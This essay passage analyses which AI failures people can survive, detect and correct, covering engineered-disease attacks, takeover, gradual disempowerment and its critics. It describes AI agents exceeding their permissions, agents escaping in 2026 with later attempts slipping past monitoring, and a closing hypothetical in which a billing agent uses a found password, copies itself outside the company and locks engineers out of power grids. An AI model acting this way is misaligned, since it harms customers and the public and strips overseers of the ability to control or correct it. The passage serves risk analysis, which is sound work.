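The table's mark for weapons refers to the worst ones, especially an engineered disease that spreads from person to person. Such a disease could be deadlier than a natural one, and an attacker could release several at once. But by the weak standard of survivability, society survives most attacks. After the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, the authorities could investigate and respond. COVID-19 killed millions, yet researchers had vaccines within a year. Someone who thinks any plausible attack would leave most governments and laboratories working could reasonably mark this type "meets".

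Aum Shinrikyo's 1993 anthrax attack was also a silent near miss. Members of the group sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, probably because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain. Scientists confirmed what had been sprayed only years later, after the group's attack on the subway. A failed attack planned with an AI system's help might look just as unremarkable to outsiders.

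The milder failures that come before such an attack are much easier to learn from. A tester may get a model to answer a question it should refuse, or a company may discover that its filters were off, as Anthropic did with its contractors' access. Researchers can also ask volunteers to try harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help and compare the results. These methods can show that a filter lets harmful material through or that a model makes novices more capable, but not how far a determined group would get with several models, textbooks and a year to practise. After a real attack, investigators might not be able to tell which of these had made the difference, especially if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers and kept no logs.

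A takeover fails the survivability condition by definition, because if people could still correct the system, they would not have lost control of it. Whether a takeover meets the detection condition is disputed, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much people could learn beforehand from weaker systems.

The escapes of 2026 were precursors of this kind, and in the table they belong with agents that exceed their permissions. Developers survived them, noticed many of them and found some of the causes. But stopping every escape a developer can see may not remove the tendency to escape. If the tendency remains, the attempts that continue will be the ones the developer's monitoring misses. The precursors therefore help more when developers use them to find a cause than when they only block the route the agent took.

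### Gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can work without people. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies therefore have to employ people and sell them things they want. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order.

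If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People can lose influence even if nobody wants that to happen and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that fund themselves with oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' consent.

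They also doubt that governments, markets and culture can keep one another in check. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, it would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

This failure could gradually weaken all three conditions. Everyone might be alive and well off, but unable to change how society works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts having little influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. The loss could be hard to notice because the economy would be growing and elections would still take place. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching other measures, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complicated new laws become. The cause would be hard to correct because it would consist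 of millions of decisions, most of them sensible for the people who made them.

Critics have disputed nearly every step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. If the systems are aligned, the more likely result is that a few owners and officials become extremely powerful. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. They add that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

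This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose influence. It is less reassuring for most people, who would have as little power to correct a few unaccountable owners as to correct an unaccountable machine.

According to the same notes, people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, with help from powerful AI. One of the paper's co-authors replied to a similar point in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, saying that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, an arms race between neighbouring states might not end, because cleverer negotiators might also find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author was unsure, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

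Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. A society that felt it was losing control would probably resist. Jedlička is right that people interpret what is happening to them and act on it, and history gives little reason to expect them to stay passive.

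But resistance depends on how much influence people still have. A general strike would stop a country within a day if people did nine-tenths of the work, but hardly anyone would notice it if they did a twentieth. The objections therefore make early correction seem likely, but they are much weaker if a society waits until the problem is obvious. Early measurement is therefore unusually valuable, even to someone who thinks the worst outcome is improbable.

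### How circumstances change the marks

The marks in the table can change as an AI system becomes more widely used. Wider use makes bias easier to detect, because the company that sells a screening tool can compare more applicants. But it can make factual errors harder to detect. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, a doctor can check the answer against other sources, but once people have copied it onto hundreds of websites, the doctor may find the same wrong dose repeated there.

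Speed matters because people usually check at fixed intervals, so the same thorough check can come too late when an agent works faster. A manager who reviews refunds once a day will find at most 24 mistakes if an agent issues one refund an hour, but could find 1.44 million if it issues a thousand a minute.

When an AI model acts autonomously, people lose a chance to intervene. If the model only recommends deleting a database, an engineer can refuse, which is why Replit's planning mode is useful. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, can no longer withdraw the copies or see how people use them, so failures are also harder to detect.

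### From a refused request to a lost grid

An agent that exceeds its permissions can be one of the easiest failures to learn from or one of the hardest. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to prepare billing reports, with permission to read customers' balances but not change them. The agent tries to correct a balance, and the database blocks the change and logs the attempt. An engineer reads the log, traces the attempt to an instruction to "make the totals match", and rewrites the instruction. This failure meets all three conditions because it harmed nobody, the log recorded it, and the engineer found its cause.

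In a worse version, the agent finds a password in a shared file and changes the balances. Forty other programs use the same account, so the log shows that the balances changed but not which program changed them. The company restores the previous day's figures, but it can't attribute the failure, and the same thing could happen again. It could have kept attribution by giving each agent its own account. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's and trusting its account no more than a stranger's.

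Now suppose the changes are small and look like routine corrections. A customer complains in the fourth month, but the company deletes its backups after thirty days. The company has also lost detection, and it learned of the changes too late to fully restore the old balances. The failure is irreversible, but the company and its customers can cope with it.

None of this requires more ability than agents had shown by 2026, but the next steps would. Suppose the agent runs on an open-weight model and copies itself to computers outside the company. Investigators eventually work out how it escaped, and the company closes the gap in its own systems, but the copies keep running. The company can no longer remove the source of the failure. Society can still respond as long as other people can find the copies and shut them down.

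If the copies then gain control of many countries' power grids and lock out the engineers, that last protection may also be lost. Almost any response depends on electricity, so the failure is no longer survivable if nobody can restore power.
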